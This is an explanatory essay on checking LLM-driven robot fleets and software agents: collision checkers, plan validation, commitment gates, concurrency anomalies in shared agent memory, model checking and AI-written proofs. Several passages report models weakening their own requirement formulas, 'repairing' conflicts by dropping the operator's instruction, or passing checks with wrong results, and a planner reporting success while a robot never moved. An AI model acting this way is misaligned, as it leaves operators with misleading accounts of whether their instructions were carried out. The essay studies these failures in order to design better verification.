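Warehouse robots and delivery drones receive their destinations as data, so a plan check only has to examine how they get there. With a language model, an operator can instead type "Move cargo from Security to Admin", and the model decides which robots go, where they stop and in what order. A checker can still test the resulting paths for collisions, but a collision-free plan may not carry out the task the operator requested.

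### Sending a conflict back to one planner

Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, compared two ways of planning for two robots. In the centralised arrangement, one language model receives both tasks and writes both plans. In the other, each robot has its own model, and a shared checker coordinates them. The paper calls this decentralised, but it is hybrid planning in the terms used here. It works as follows:

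1. Each model receives a map in the form of a graph, along with its robot's start, goal and targets. It writes a symbolic plan, which is a list of places to visit in order.
2. Conventional path-finding software connects the places into a route. With timing added, this becomes a trajectory ξᵢ, where ξᵢ(t) is the position of robot i at time t.
3. The checker tests whether each pair of robots i and j stays far enough apart: ‖ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d_min for every t from 0 to T, the end of the mission.
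4. If the test fails, the checker sends one robot's model the predicted time and place of the conflict, the identity of the other robot and the smallest predicted distance. That model writes a new plan, while the other robot keeps its own.
5. The process repeats from step 2 until the checker predicts no conflict.

The main test used CARLA, a driving simulator. Two cars shared a road network, and each had to visit its targets in any order and return to its start. Trials used 2, 5 or 9 targets. A trial failed if a car missed a target or the cars came within 7 metres of each other.

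With few targets, the single model took less time because it could allow for both cars from the start, while the separate models needed extra rounds of replanning. The difference shrank with more targets. The reported time for the separate models is an average over the two, so their total computation time was twice that figure. Finishing without a collision also became harder with more targets. The routes are longer, and a car can visit 9 targets in 362,880 orders, compared with 120 for 5 targets. Khatana and colleagues measured planning time and path length but didn't report success rates, so it is unclear how much harder the task became.

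The format of the map also affected the routes. The models consistently wrote routes that followed the road network when they received a list of each place's neighbours. With raw coordinates, they sometimes found shorter routes but also placed waypoints off the map.

The check applies to predicted trajectories, and real robots drift from them. Its formula covers every instant, but a program compares positions only at a finite number of times, so it can miss a collision. If two cars drove towards each other at 10 metres per second each and the program compared their positions once a second, it could record them 10 metres apart before they met and 10 metres apart afterwards, and accept the plan. Khatana and colleagues leave formal certification to future work. They also tested the method on Crazyflie drones, which are small quadcopters, but they flew two only in simulation and one in reality,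 so the physical test provides no evidence about coordination between real robots.

They also don't prove that the loop ends. If the checker always sends the conflict to the same model, the other robot never gives way, so the loop can fail as priority-order planning did in the corridor with a passing bay. Alternating between the two models would help, but a language model might still repeat a plan that has already failed.

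### Four questions about one command

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) follows operators' commands through a system with twenty simulated robots. A language model writes a typed plan, a tree of permitted actions such as moving a set of robots to a set of goals or assembling a formation. Other software validates the plan and sometimes corrects it. A path planner coordinates the robots, and an evaluator uses their positions to decide when each task is complete.

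Tuzov and colleagues separate four questions about such a system. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to any other:

| Question | What a yes establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the format valid? | The plan uses permitted actions and fields | The plan describes a formation with the wrong shape |
| Is the meaning right? | The robots and goals match the command | Two deliveries share a drop-off point, where two robots can't both stand |
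| Is the geometry feasible? | The robots can reach their goals | An unnecessary robot has a perfectly good route |
| Is the task complete? | The right events occurred in the position data | A robot visited both zones without carrying anything |

The last row follows from how the evaluator works. It samples positions five times a second and counts a visit as complete if one sample lies within 1.5 metres of the target. It counts a delivery as complete when the first robot detected in the pickup zone later appears in the drop-off zone. The evaluator doesn't measure collisions or check whether the robot handled any cargo.

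To answer the first question and part of the second, the researchers built a benchmark of 44 commands and tried each five times per model. Five models running on a local computer produced plans that passed in 70.0 to 87.3 per cent of attempts. The best result from a larger hosted model was 95.0 per cent. Forcing the output to follow the plan format did not reliably help, and it reduced one local model's score from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent. A plan can also pass without fully matching its command. One test, for example, checks that the plan names the right robots and gives them distinct goals, but not that the goals have the coordinates in the command. No robots moved in the benchmark, so it can't show how often a passing plan would have worked.

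In three of 13 simulated runs with a language model, a plan that had passed validation sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already going to make. Each assignment was valid alone, and all three missions succeeded. But if the extra robot had reached the pickup first and had no onward trip, the evaluator would have waited for the wrong robot to arrive at the drop-off. The researchers added a rule that keeps the robot with the onward trip and removes the other. The rule corrected the plan in two further runs.

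When two deliveries had the same drop-off point, another rule moved one robot's goal 0.75 metres to the left and the other's 0.75 metres to the right. Both new goals were inside the original 1.5-metre zone, so this preserved the task. Two runs without the rule completed eight of nine tasks, and three later runs with it completed all nine, but other software had also changed in between.

One formation error went uncorrected. An operator asked for a column, and the first plan placed three followers 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the new plan placed the followers beside the leader, in a line 4.5 metres wide. The plan passed validation, and the robots assembled in the wrong shape. The path planner then found no route for the group's next move, but its error message did not indicate that the shape was wrong.

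In another run, the path planner reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the command had included, was still at its starting position. Replanning had removed robot 0 from the set of robots that the arrival check used, so the message was accurate for the remaining robots. The final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, but an operator who saw only the planner's message would have believed it had succeeded.

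All 18 runs in the main series completed their tasks, but this isn't an estimate of the success rate. Five of the runs used no language model. In one group of five that did, only three of the original runs completed the mission, and the other two stalled after four of five tasks. Tuzov and colleagues then added the rule against duplicate pickups and replaced the two stalled runs with successful ones. They disclose the replacement and don't claim a success rate from the series.

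### Merging subplans that a planner has verified

A classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions from a known initial state to a stated goal, can produce plans that are correct by construction. *EmboTeam* (Zeng, Wang and Li, 2026) combines such a planner with a language model. The model divides an instruction into subtasks that a single robot can do, assigns them to robots, and writes each as a problem in PDDL. The planner then solves each problem separately.

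Each subplan is correct for its own problem, which leaves out what the other robots are doing. Suppose two robots are preparing a meal. Their subplans can conflict in three ways:

- **Time.** One robot starts slicing a tomato before the other has brought it.
- **Resources.** Both robots plan to use the only knife at the same moment.
- **State.** One robot closes the fridge after taking out the tomato, while the other's subplan assumes that the fridge is open.

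The system, first published in January 2026, therefore has a merging step that looks for these conflicts, reorders actions and adds points where one robot waits for another. In one version of the paper, this step is a language model given a few worked examples. The classical planner's guarantee then doesn't extend to the merged plan, because nothing proves that the model found every conflict. Asking a model to review its own work is a weak substitute for a proof, because, as Dantas and colleagues warn, a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it during the review.

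Checks during execution catch some of what the merge misses. The robots share a blackboard, a common store of facts about the task. Before each action, a robot waits for any event the action depends on and tests the action's preconditions. Afterwards, it checks that the action had its intended effect and updates the blackboard. If a robot fails and can't recover, it reports the failure on the blackboard so that the robots that depend on it don't wait forever. This avoids a possible deadlock but leaves the task unfinished.

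Zeng and colleagues tested the system on 42 simulated household tasks in 8 layouts, with teams of two to four robots. It completed 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with 12 per cent for LaMMA-P, an earlier system that also combines a language model with a classical planner. The table separates tasks that robots could do independently from tasks in which one robot had to wait for another's result. "Executable" means the simulator could carry out the actions, whether or not they achieved the goal.

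| System | Success, independent | Success, dependent | Executable, independent | Executable, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMMA-P | 14% | 10% | 81% | 83% |
| Full system | 71% | 38% | 76% | 71% |
| Without planner search and merging | 43% | 19% | 82% | 51% |
| Without synchronisation | 48% | 10% | 83% | 56% |
| Without recovery | 33% | 19% | 97% | 95% |

Removing synchronisation reduced success on dependent tasks from 38 to 10 per cent, which is as low as LaMMA-P's rate. The version without recovery almost always produced executable actions, yet it failed most tasks. A check that tested only whether robots could carry out a plan would have rated this version above the full system. All results in the table come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in dividing up the work, but they would still need some way to coordinate subplans that a planner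 has solved separately.

### A gate between proposals and commitments

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, give a language model no authority to change a mission directly. The system, from June 2026, keeps a tree-like record of all tasks and a blackboard of current facts, such as which robot is using which workstation. A language model or any other program may propose an assignment, a delay or a repair. Conventional software then applies six checks, and a proposal must pass all of them:

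- **Dependencies.** The tasks that must come first are complete.
- **Capabilities.** The assigned robots have the abilities that the task requires.
- **Energy.** No robot's battery would fall below its reserve.
- **Timing.** The new work fits the robots' existing commitments.
- **Resources.** Two tasks don't need the same exclusive workstation or space at the same time.
- **Boundaries.** A repair leaves completed work, protected commitments and safety holds unchanged.

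If a proposal passes, the system updates the assignment and reservation records in one indivisible step, so other software cannot read a new assignment without its matching reservation. If the proposal fails, the system makes no new commitment and existing work continues.

Tang and colleagues prove that an accepted proposal preserves every constraint the six checks cover. The proof assumes that the records are current and conservative. For example, they must never overstate a robot's remaining energy. If the records still list a blocked aisle as open, the gate can approve a plan that sends a robot into it. The researchers don't claim that the robots are physically safe or that the mission will finish. They leave collision avoidance to other software, as Faruq and colleagues do.

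In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the system completed every task in all five runs, with no invalid commitments or resource conflicts. Simulated versions of two existing methods averaged 200 and 133 invalid commitments per run. In a construction simulation with about 200 tasks and 30 runs, removing the gate raised the average number of invalid commitments from 0 to 26.7. The full system completed 92 per cent of these tasks, and 90 per cent in a larger version of the simulation. These rates are consistent with a guarantee that covers safety but not progress.

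The zeros are unsurprising, because the evaluation counts violations of much the same constraints that a correctly programmed gate would enforce. In the construction tests, a formula based on travel and energy use, rather than a language model, ranked the assignments, so the results are little evidence of how the gate would cope with a language model's mistakes. The tests are more informative about computing time. Verification time rose from 16 to 150 seconds when the number of tasks increased from about 200 to 330, because the system had almost four times as many proposals to check at each decision. Verification took more than 90 per cent of the running time in both cases.

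### When a repair changes the task

A gate that only accepts or rejects proposals leaves the proposer to repair the rejected ones. If a language model makes the repair, it may remove the conflict by changing what the robots are supposed to do.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, give an example with two trucks and a robotic arm. The trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel within 20 seconds, stay at least 1 metre apart, and then let the arm unload them. The model writes a plan and a set of temporal formulas that express the requirements. A first check looks for contradictions between the two, and finds that the plan starts unloading while the trucks are still driving. Once the model has corrected this, other software tries to compute the actual motions and reports why it fails. Both trucks travel at 1 metre per second:

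| Attempt | Truck 1, from (0,0) to (10,10) | Truck 2, from (0,10) to (10,0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight, 14 m | Straight, 14 m | Both reach (5,5) at the same time |
| 2 | Through (10,5), 16 m | Wide detour, 37 m | No collision, but truck 2 is 17 seconds late |
| 3 | Through (10,0), 20 m | Through (0,0), 20 m | At least 7 m apart, and both arrive at 20 seconds |

The third plan meets every requirement, although it has no time to spare. Sending the trucks one after the other would also have prevented the collision, but it would have taken 28 seconds and missed the deadline. In a mission without a deadline, such a plan could pass the check. Dai and colleagues report a similar case. After the checker reported collisions, the model put two truck movements in sequence that the user had asked for in parallel. The plan was safe and executable, but no longer followed the instruction.

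In 140 runs with GPT-5, covering 28 missions, the system found feasible motions in 128 runs, or 91.4 per cent. Scripts and manual inspection showed that 123 of these, or 87.9 per cent of all runs, satisfied the original instruction. The other five did not, although they had passed every automatic check in the loop. The loop is clearly useful. On the missions that involved stacking blocks, GPT-5 succeeded in 85 per cent of runs when it received detailed failure reports and in 50 per cent when the system told it only that an error had occurred. Fixed limits on attempts ensure that the loop ends, if necessary by reporting failure.

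One weakness of this design is that the same model writes both the plan and the formulas, and may revise either when they disagree. It can therefore resolve a contradiction by weakening the formulas. If it misunderstands the instruction in the same way in both, they won't contradict each other and the error will go undetected.

*NSDL* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts repairs much more. Its model takes a picture of a room, lists the goals that still need work, and sketches which robot should do what. A conventional program then adds missing steps, such as opening a cabinet, and schedules the actions. It can add to the sketch but can't delete or change anything in it. If the program rejects the sketch, the model may revise the assignments and steps but not the list of goals.

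This prevents a repair from altering the goals, but it also means that nothing corrects a wrong list. On a benchmark of 560 tasks, the conventional program nearly eliminated invalid plans. One version of the system had only 1 plan rejected, compared with 23.2 per cent without the program. However, only 289 of the 559 valid plans were correct. Of the rest, 143 left a goal unmet, 109 were impossible in the actual room, often because a robot tried to take an object from a closed cabinet, and 18 were too long.

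The safest policy is to store the operator's requirements where no planner or repair program can change them, and to compare them with what the robots finally do. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived. Comparing the robots requested with those that arrived would have exposed the missing robot 0. The record should also state which changes the operator permits, such as moving a drop-off by 0.75 metres inside its zone. Driving two trucks in sequence is not acceptable if the operator asked for parallel movement.

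These comparisons take very little computation, but they depend on a correct record of the requirements, which a language model usually has to write too. Software agents face the same difficulty when a model translates their rules into logic. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the model made errors on 230 goals that needed action, and 91 per cent of those goals were missing from its list. Comparing the robots' actions with that list would have revealed none of the omissions, so someone has to check the list against the operator's own words and the room itself.

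## Software agents that share memory and tools

Language-model agents that write software, answer customers or book travel often share a store of data and a set of tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "charge a card". One agent can then act on a record that another has just changed. The same problem arises in databases whenever several transactions run at once, and database designers have had good remedies for decades. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) adapts these remedies to language-model agents and gives machine-checked proofs that they work.

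### Transactions that last half a minute

A database transaction reads some records, computes a result and writes it back, usually within milliseconds. Meanwhile, the database can lock the records so that nobody else changes them, or give the transaction a snapshot, a fixed view of the data as they stood at one moment. An agent's operation also reads, computes and writes, but its computing step is a language model generating text, which takes seconds or minutes. If other agents change a record at random times, once a minute on average, the chance of a change is about 1 in 6,000 during a 10-millisecond transaction and 39 per cent during a 30-second generation. A lock would prevent the change, but other agents that need the record would have to wait half a minute.

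Khan points out two further differences from databases. The set of available tools can change while an agent is working, which classical database theory doesn't model. Many of the agents' actions, such as sending an email, are also irreversible, whereas a database can undo an unfinished transaction.

In Khan's model, an operation first records the values it reads and the tools available at the time. After the language model generates its response, the operation commits all its changes to the shared store in one indivisible step. Effects outside the store, such as sending emails, happen one at a time and may come before the commit.

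### Four anomalies

Database researchers use "anomalies" to mean faults that concurrent transactions can cause. Khan uses TLA+ to define four anomalies for agents. The TLA+ model checker found an example of each with at most two agents, two memory cells and four operations. Adding idle agents wouldn't prevent any of these faults, so larger teams can have them too.

In a stale generation, an agent commits work based on a value that another agent has changed in the meantime. Khan illustrates this with a travel booking:

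| Time | Flight agent | Another agent | Trip date in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the date and starts writing the booking | | 14 June |
| 1 | Still writing | Changes the date for the user | 21 June |
| 2 | Books a flight for 14 June | | 21 June |

Formally, operation i is stale if another agent's operation j writes to a cell that i has read, with read(i) < write(j) < write(i), and the new value differs from the one i read. The slow enactor's operation at AWS was stale in this sense. A snapshot doesn't prevent stale operations, because 14 June was the correct date when the flight agent read it. The store has to check at commit time that the value is still current.

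A phantom tool disappears between an agent's decision to use it and the call:

| Time | Agent | Tools available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the list and chooses "charge card" | "charge card", "send invoice" |
| 1 | Works out the details of the payment | "send invoice" |
| 2 | Calls "charge card", which no longer exists | "send invoice" |

A causal cascade occurs when the system cancels one operation but keeps another that relied on it:

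| Time | Event | Plan | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The planner commits a plan to refund a customer | In force | |
| 1 | The executor reads the plan and commits the refund | In force | In force |
| 2 | The supervisor retracts the plan | Cancelled | In force |

To prevent this, the store records which operations each operation relied on, directly or indirectly. When it cancels one, it also cancels every operation that depended on it. It must do this before the system sends the refund, because cancelling the record doesn't recover the money.

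Tool-effect reordering needs only one agent. The agent issues several actions in a deliberate order, and the system completes them in a different one. Khan reproduced this in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, with a task that involved setting up a database:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent issues five calls in the right order, from "create database" to "enable live traffic", and LangGraph starts them all at once |
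| 1 | The fastest call, "enable live traffic", finishes |
| 2 | "Create database" finishes, after traffic has already been on its way |

GPT-4o mini issued several tool calls at once in all 30 runs, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. Llama 3.2 issued several at once in only 3 of 30 runs, and the order was wrong in 2 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so these rates don't apply to real deployments, but the fault is in the released software. It is easy to miss because the conversation record always listed the results in the intended order. When Khan made LangGraph finish each call before starting the next, all 33 batches took effect in the right order.

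### What the 274 proof obligations cover

Khan wrote the stores and the detection software in Rust and checked them with Verus. This tool breaks a claim about a Rust program into small logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver proved all 274:

| What the obligations concern | Number |
|---|---|
| Detectors that search a log of operations for the four anomalies | 24 |
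| Three designs for a store that prevents stale generation | 40 |
| The match between these designs and the Rust code | 84 |
| Cancelling dependent operations, to prevent causal cascades | 52 |
| Ordering tool calls, to prevent reordering | 18 |
| Fixing or rechecking the tool list, to prevent phantom tools | 14 |
| Other results, including locks, copied data and the combination of all protections | 42 |

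Every detector except the cascade detector reports exactly the anomalies that its definition describes. An ordinary log doesn't show which operations the system cancelled, so the cascade detector reports every read of a value that no surviving operation wrote. This catches all the cascades that matter but also raises false alarms about values that were in the store from the beginning.

One of the three store designs locks a record before an agent reads it. A second lets agents work freely but rejects a commit if anything the agent read has since changed, much as the drone directory rejects a plan with an outdated version number. The third makes this check only for operations that write to the store, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something.

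Khan also proves that the protections work together. This took only five more proof obligations, because one protection acts on stored records, another on the order of tool calls and a third on the tool list. A step in one area can't affect the others, so the separate proofs can be combined into a guarantee about the whole store.

The proofs hold even if a language model answers the same prompt differently each time. They rely on Verus, its solver and its standard library being correct, on two axioms about how the program represents names and empty values, and on three unproved statements about Rust's locks. These assumptions are modest, but the simplicity of the model is a greater restriction. The main results cover only a single store without copies, in which all the changes from one operation take effect together.

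### Tests of the protections

Khan tested the protection against causal cascades on chains of two, three and five operations, with 1,000 scripted scenarios for each length. Cascades occurred in every scenario with an unprotected store and in none with the protected store. Similar tests of reordering and phantom tools gave the same result. The scenarios were designed to fail without protection, and the proofs already imply that they cannot fail with it, so the tests mainly confirm that the protections work as running code.

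In a further test with real language models, a planner wrote a one-line plan for an ambiguous support ticket, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. In 200 sessions per model, the supervisor retracted 31 plans with GPT-4o mini, 89 with Llama 3.2 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan replayed the sessions through both kinds of store. In all 120 sessions with a retraction, the unprotected store kept the executor's result and the protected store removed it. The protected store kept the executor's result in the other 480 sessions.

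Protection against stale generation can add little overhead. When three agents handled a ticket in turn, stale generation occurred in 33 of 100 sessions without protection, in none with locks, and in 3 with the design that checks only writes. In those three sessions, an agent read an outdated ticket and handed the work on without writing to the store. Locks raised the cost of these sessions by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the commit added about 8 per cent to the text generated on one workload and no clearly measurable amount on the others. When many agents compete for the same records, each rejected commit requires roughly one extra generation.

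It is unclear how often real systems need this protection. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from six agent frameworks, mostly because their agents rarely read and rewrite shared data. In a test based on public example code, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. The risk therefore depends on the design, and will grow if more developers give their agents shared memory. Khan also reproduced a simpler fault in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, a lost update, in which one write silently overwrites another.

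An outdated value doesn't always change what an agent does. Khan replaced the outdated value with the current one and compared the agents' decisions. The decision changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer agent assessing a shared document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer agent, and in none of 100 for an editor agent writing new text.

### Current data can still be wrong

A store that prevents all four anomalies ensures that the flight agent uses the date currently stored, but that date may be wrong. If an agent misreads the user's message and writes 12 June, the store records a valid change, and the flight and hotel agents both read that date and book for it without any anomaly. Khan leaves invented and malicious values outside the model because nothing in the log distinguishes them from genuine ones.

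Similarly, the guarantee about tools ensures that a tool has the same name and inputs as when the agent chose it, but not that the tool works as described. To find such errors, a verifier has to compare what the agents plan or produce with what the user wanted.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

One way to verify a plan is to translate it into a form that a model checker can read. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used a language model to turn a written plan into a state model and its goal into a temporal-logic formula. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the state model satisfied the formula.

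Suppose the plan is to back up a database, upgrade it and restart the service. The state model has a true-or-false variable for each fact (backed_up, upgraded, running) and a stage variable that steps through the actions in order. Each action becomes a rule, such as "at stage 2, if backed_up is true, upgraded becomes true". The formula is F (upgraded ∧ running). If the plan leaves out the backup, upgraded never becomes true and NuSMV reports a counterexample. But if the language model omits the backup condition from the upgrade rule, the same faulty plan passes.

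Ramani and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems, where the task was to tell valid plans from invalid ones. For comparison, they also asked the same language models for a direct judgement:

| Language model | Method | Unusable output | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
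| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

If unusable output counts as an error, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to about 89 per cent. Model checking also took three times as long as asking GPT-5 for a direct judgement. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the model and the formula to see what NuSMV checked, whereas a direct judgement comes without a proof. This helps only if someone does inspect them, because Ramani and colleagues found plans that passed although GPT-5's model didn't fully match what the plan intended.

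The method also checks only one sequence of actions, because the stage variable fixes their order. It can't find a fault that depends on how several agents' actions interleave. Finding such a fault would require a stage variable for each agent, and NuSMV would have to search every combination of stages, which would bring back state explosion.

Older figures on translation are much worse. The scores of 24.8 and 34.2 per cent for PDDL came from GPT-4o and a fine-tuned model. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues give 44.4 to 86.1 per cent, depending on how a 2023 tool resolved ambiguities. Newer results are better but measure different things. In the PlanBench test, GPT-5 produced far less unusable output than GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues' robot system also used GPT-5, and usually followed the original instruction after automatic feedback. Neither result shows how often a current model captures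 the meaning of a requirement at the first attempt.

Better models will make fewer errors when translating requirements into logic, but some requirements are ambiguous to begin with. For example, "Book the cheapest flight" does not specify whether the price should include a suitcase. A translator can formalise either version correctly, but only the user can say which one is right.

### A test for every subtask

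Another approach avoids logic and has the planner write tests. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe a system called VeriMAP, which works as follows:

1. A planner divides the task into subtasks and specifies which results each one needs from the others. Every result has a fixed name and format.
2. For each subtask, the planner also writes tests. Some are short Python programs, and others are questions in ordinary language for a language model to answer.
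3. An executor carries out one subtask. It sees its own instructions and inputs but not the overall task.
4. The subtask passes only if it passes every test. Otherwise the executor tries again with the error messages, up to three times in all.
5. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts. The default limit is five rounds.

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the executor. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with a team whose results a language model checked against the subtask instructions. The last column shows how often VeriMAP's tests passed a wrong result:

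| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone, correct | Team with general checks, correct | VeriMAP, correct | VeriMAP, wrong but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programming | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% |
| Hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% |

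VeriMAP had the highest accuracy on every benchmark, though it barely beat GPT-4.1 alone on olympiad problems. The results were more mixed with other planners. OpenAI's o3 raised VeriMAP's score on olympiad problems to 68.4 per cent, but on the news questions VeriMAP did worse than the team with general checks.

A passed test is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than the accuracy suggests. If the figures are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, 58.8 per cent of VeriMAP's olympiad answers were wrong, and about 94 per cent of those wrong answers passed. In school mathematics, nearly every wrong answer passed. Stricter tests can also reject correct results, as VeriMAP did in 21.6 per cent of the hard programming tasks.

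In one olympiad problem, a Python test supplied by VeriMAP's planner caught an error that a general check missed. The problem asks for a number x that does not solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so both look like answers. But substituting −2 makes the left side zero for every a, while substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, so only 2 is correct. The general check examined the last step alone and accepted both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the next step along with the test, and the executor corrected its answer after the test exposed the error.

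### From passed tests to a property of the whole

If the tests for n subtasks establish the conditions T₁ to Tₙ, they guarantee a requirement φ for the whole task only if T₁ ∧ … ∧ Tₙ → φ. The same is true of the promises in assume-guarantee reasoning. VeriMAP doesn't prove that this implication holds. Suppose a trip may cost at most £1,000, and the planner's tests allow up to £600 each for the flight and the hotel. A £550 flight and a £500 hotel pass both tests, but the trip costs £1,050. If the hotel limit were £400, any trip that passed both tests would be within budget.

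The implication can also fail because of timing. The flight agent might book 14 June, and the hotel agent might book 21 June after the date in the store changes. Each can still pass a test that its booking matches the date it read. VeriMAP reduces this risk by running one subtask at a time and passing named values between subtasks. A team that works in parallel on a shared store needs both tests for content and a store that rejects outdated work.

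A final test of the complete result would catch both the excessive cost and the mismatched dates, provided it runs before any agent pays. It would cover only one run, and another run might produce different bookings. It also wouldn't catch the error if the planner had misinterpreted the budget, because the same planner writes the task instructions and the tests.

### What the review of 38 studies adds

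These gaps are typical of the wider research. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only two verified several language-model agents. Two studies divide specifications by subject, such as memory, tools and human approval, rather than by agent. None of the 38 offers a general method for proving agents correct separately and combining the results. The review lists assume-guarantee contracts between agents as a direction for future research, and mentions Khan's work as one of two recent tools that could help.

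The review also found that blocking individual unsafe actions seldom led agents to complete tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rated their certainty in nine main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Most of these claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting, and no independent team has replicated any of them.

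The review reports weaknesses in how its studies were selected. One person made the selection. When three of the researchers later screened the results of a repeated search, they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed and agreed that three of the included studies didn't fit its criteria. There may therefore be more work on teams of agents than the review suggests, but probably not enough to change its overall findings.

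### How much a proof costs now

The effort required used to be the main reason few people proved software correct. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the machine-checked proof of the CompCert compiler is eight times as long as the compiler itself. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

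In that October 2026 project, Anthropic and the company Theorem had the language model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned such tests into proofs that cover every input up to a fixed size, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

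EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover race conditions, because the test programs are single-threaded.

A month earlier, Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read these lines to trust the result. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that a proof checker is a small program that rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the language model sometimes writes nonsense, because the model then tries again.

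Several parts of a multi-agent system suit this method well:

- **Plan checkers.** A program that compares paths or volumes is short and has a clear purpose. A proof would remove the risk that a fault in one drone operator's comparison lets a conflicting plan through.
- **Approval protocols.** Engineers could repeat a cheap proof after every code change, including small ones like those that introduced the race at AWS.
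- **Shared stores.** Khan's proofs show that a verified store for agents is feasible. Cheaper proofs could extend the guarantee to stores with several copies and to the locks that Khan had to take on trust.

Checkers and stores run concurrently, so their proofs need invariants that hold under every interleaving, which are harder to find than those for single-threaded tests. Making proofs easier to produce also can't overturn the theorems about agents with partial views. But checkers and stores are realistic targets for verification because they are existing programs with limited jobs.

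### Whether guarantees will scale

Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, and would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Galois, a formal methods company and so an interested party, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security could come to depend on proving software free of vulnerabilities instead of racing to patch them. Anthropic's results since Kleppmann's prediction support the view that proofs themselves will become easy to produce.

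*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a post on the blog astrangeattractor, is more cautious. It recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines. It also calls for better benchmarks for writing specifications, and for other security measures that can cover larger programs sooner. Dantas and colleagues, who see specification as the bottleneck, go further and warn that even a perfect verifier gives false assurance if the formula it checks is wrong.

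Much of this problem did not arise for the 123 libraries because "does not crash" means the same for every program, and their existing tests determined what to check. Khan's anomalies are also general. Stale generation is defined only in terms of reads, writes and times, so the definition applies equally to travel bookings and medical records. Guarantees of this kind can become common quickly as proofs become easier to produce. But someone has to define "the trip suits the traveller" again for every task.

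The best reply to the sceptics is that people can review a short specification more easily than a long program. A budget limit fits on one line, and a traveller can confirm it without understanding the proof. Review works well for listed requirements but less well for missing ones, like the goals left off the list in the household-robot tests by Tan and colleagues, because a reader has to notice that they are missing.

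The model of the world is even harder to check. Agents deal with airlines, websites and people, whose behaviour no manual fully describes, whereas a processor has a published description and its behaviour rarely changes. If a booking tool reports success but the airline never issues the ticket, the store will contain a false record that passes every consistency check. A proof can include the assumption that the tool reports correctly, but checking that assumption requires evidence from the airline.

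A more powerful prover doesn't correct a bad model either. An AI system could have proved that the one-step TLA+ model of the AWS enactors was safe, and the real system would still have failed.
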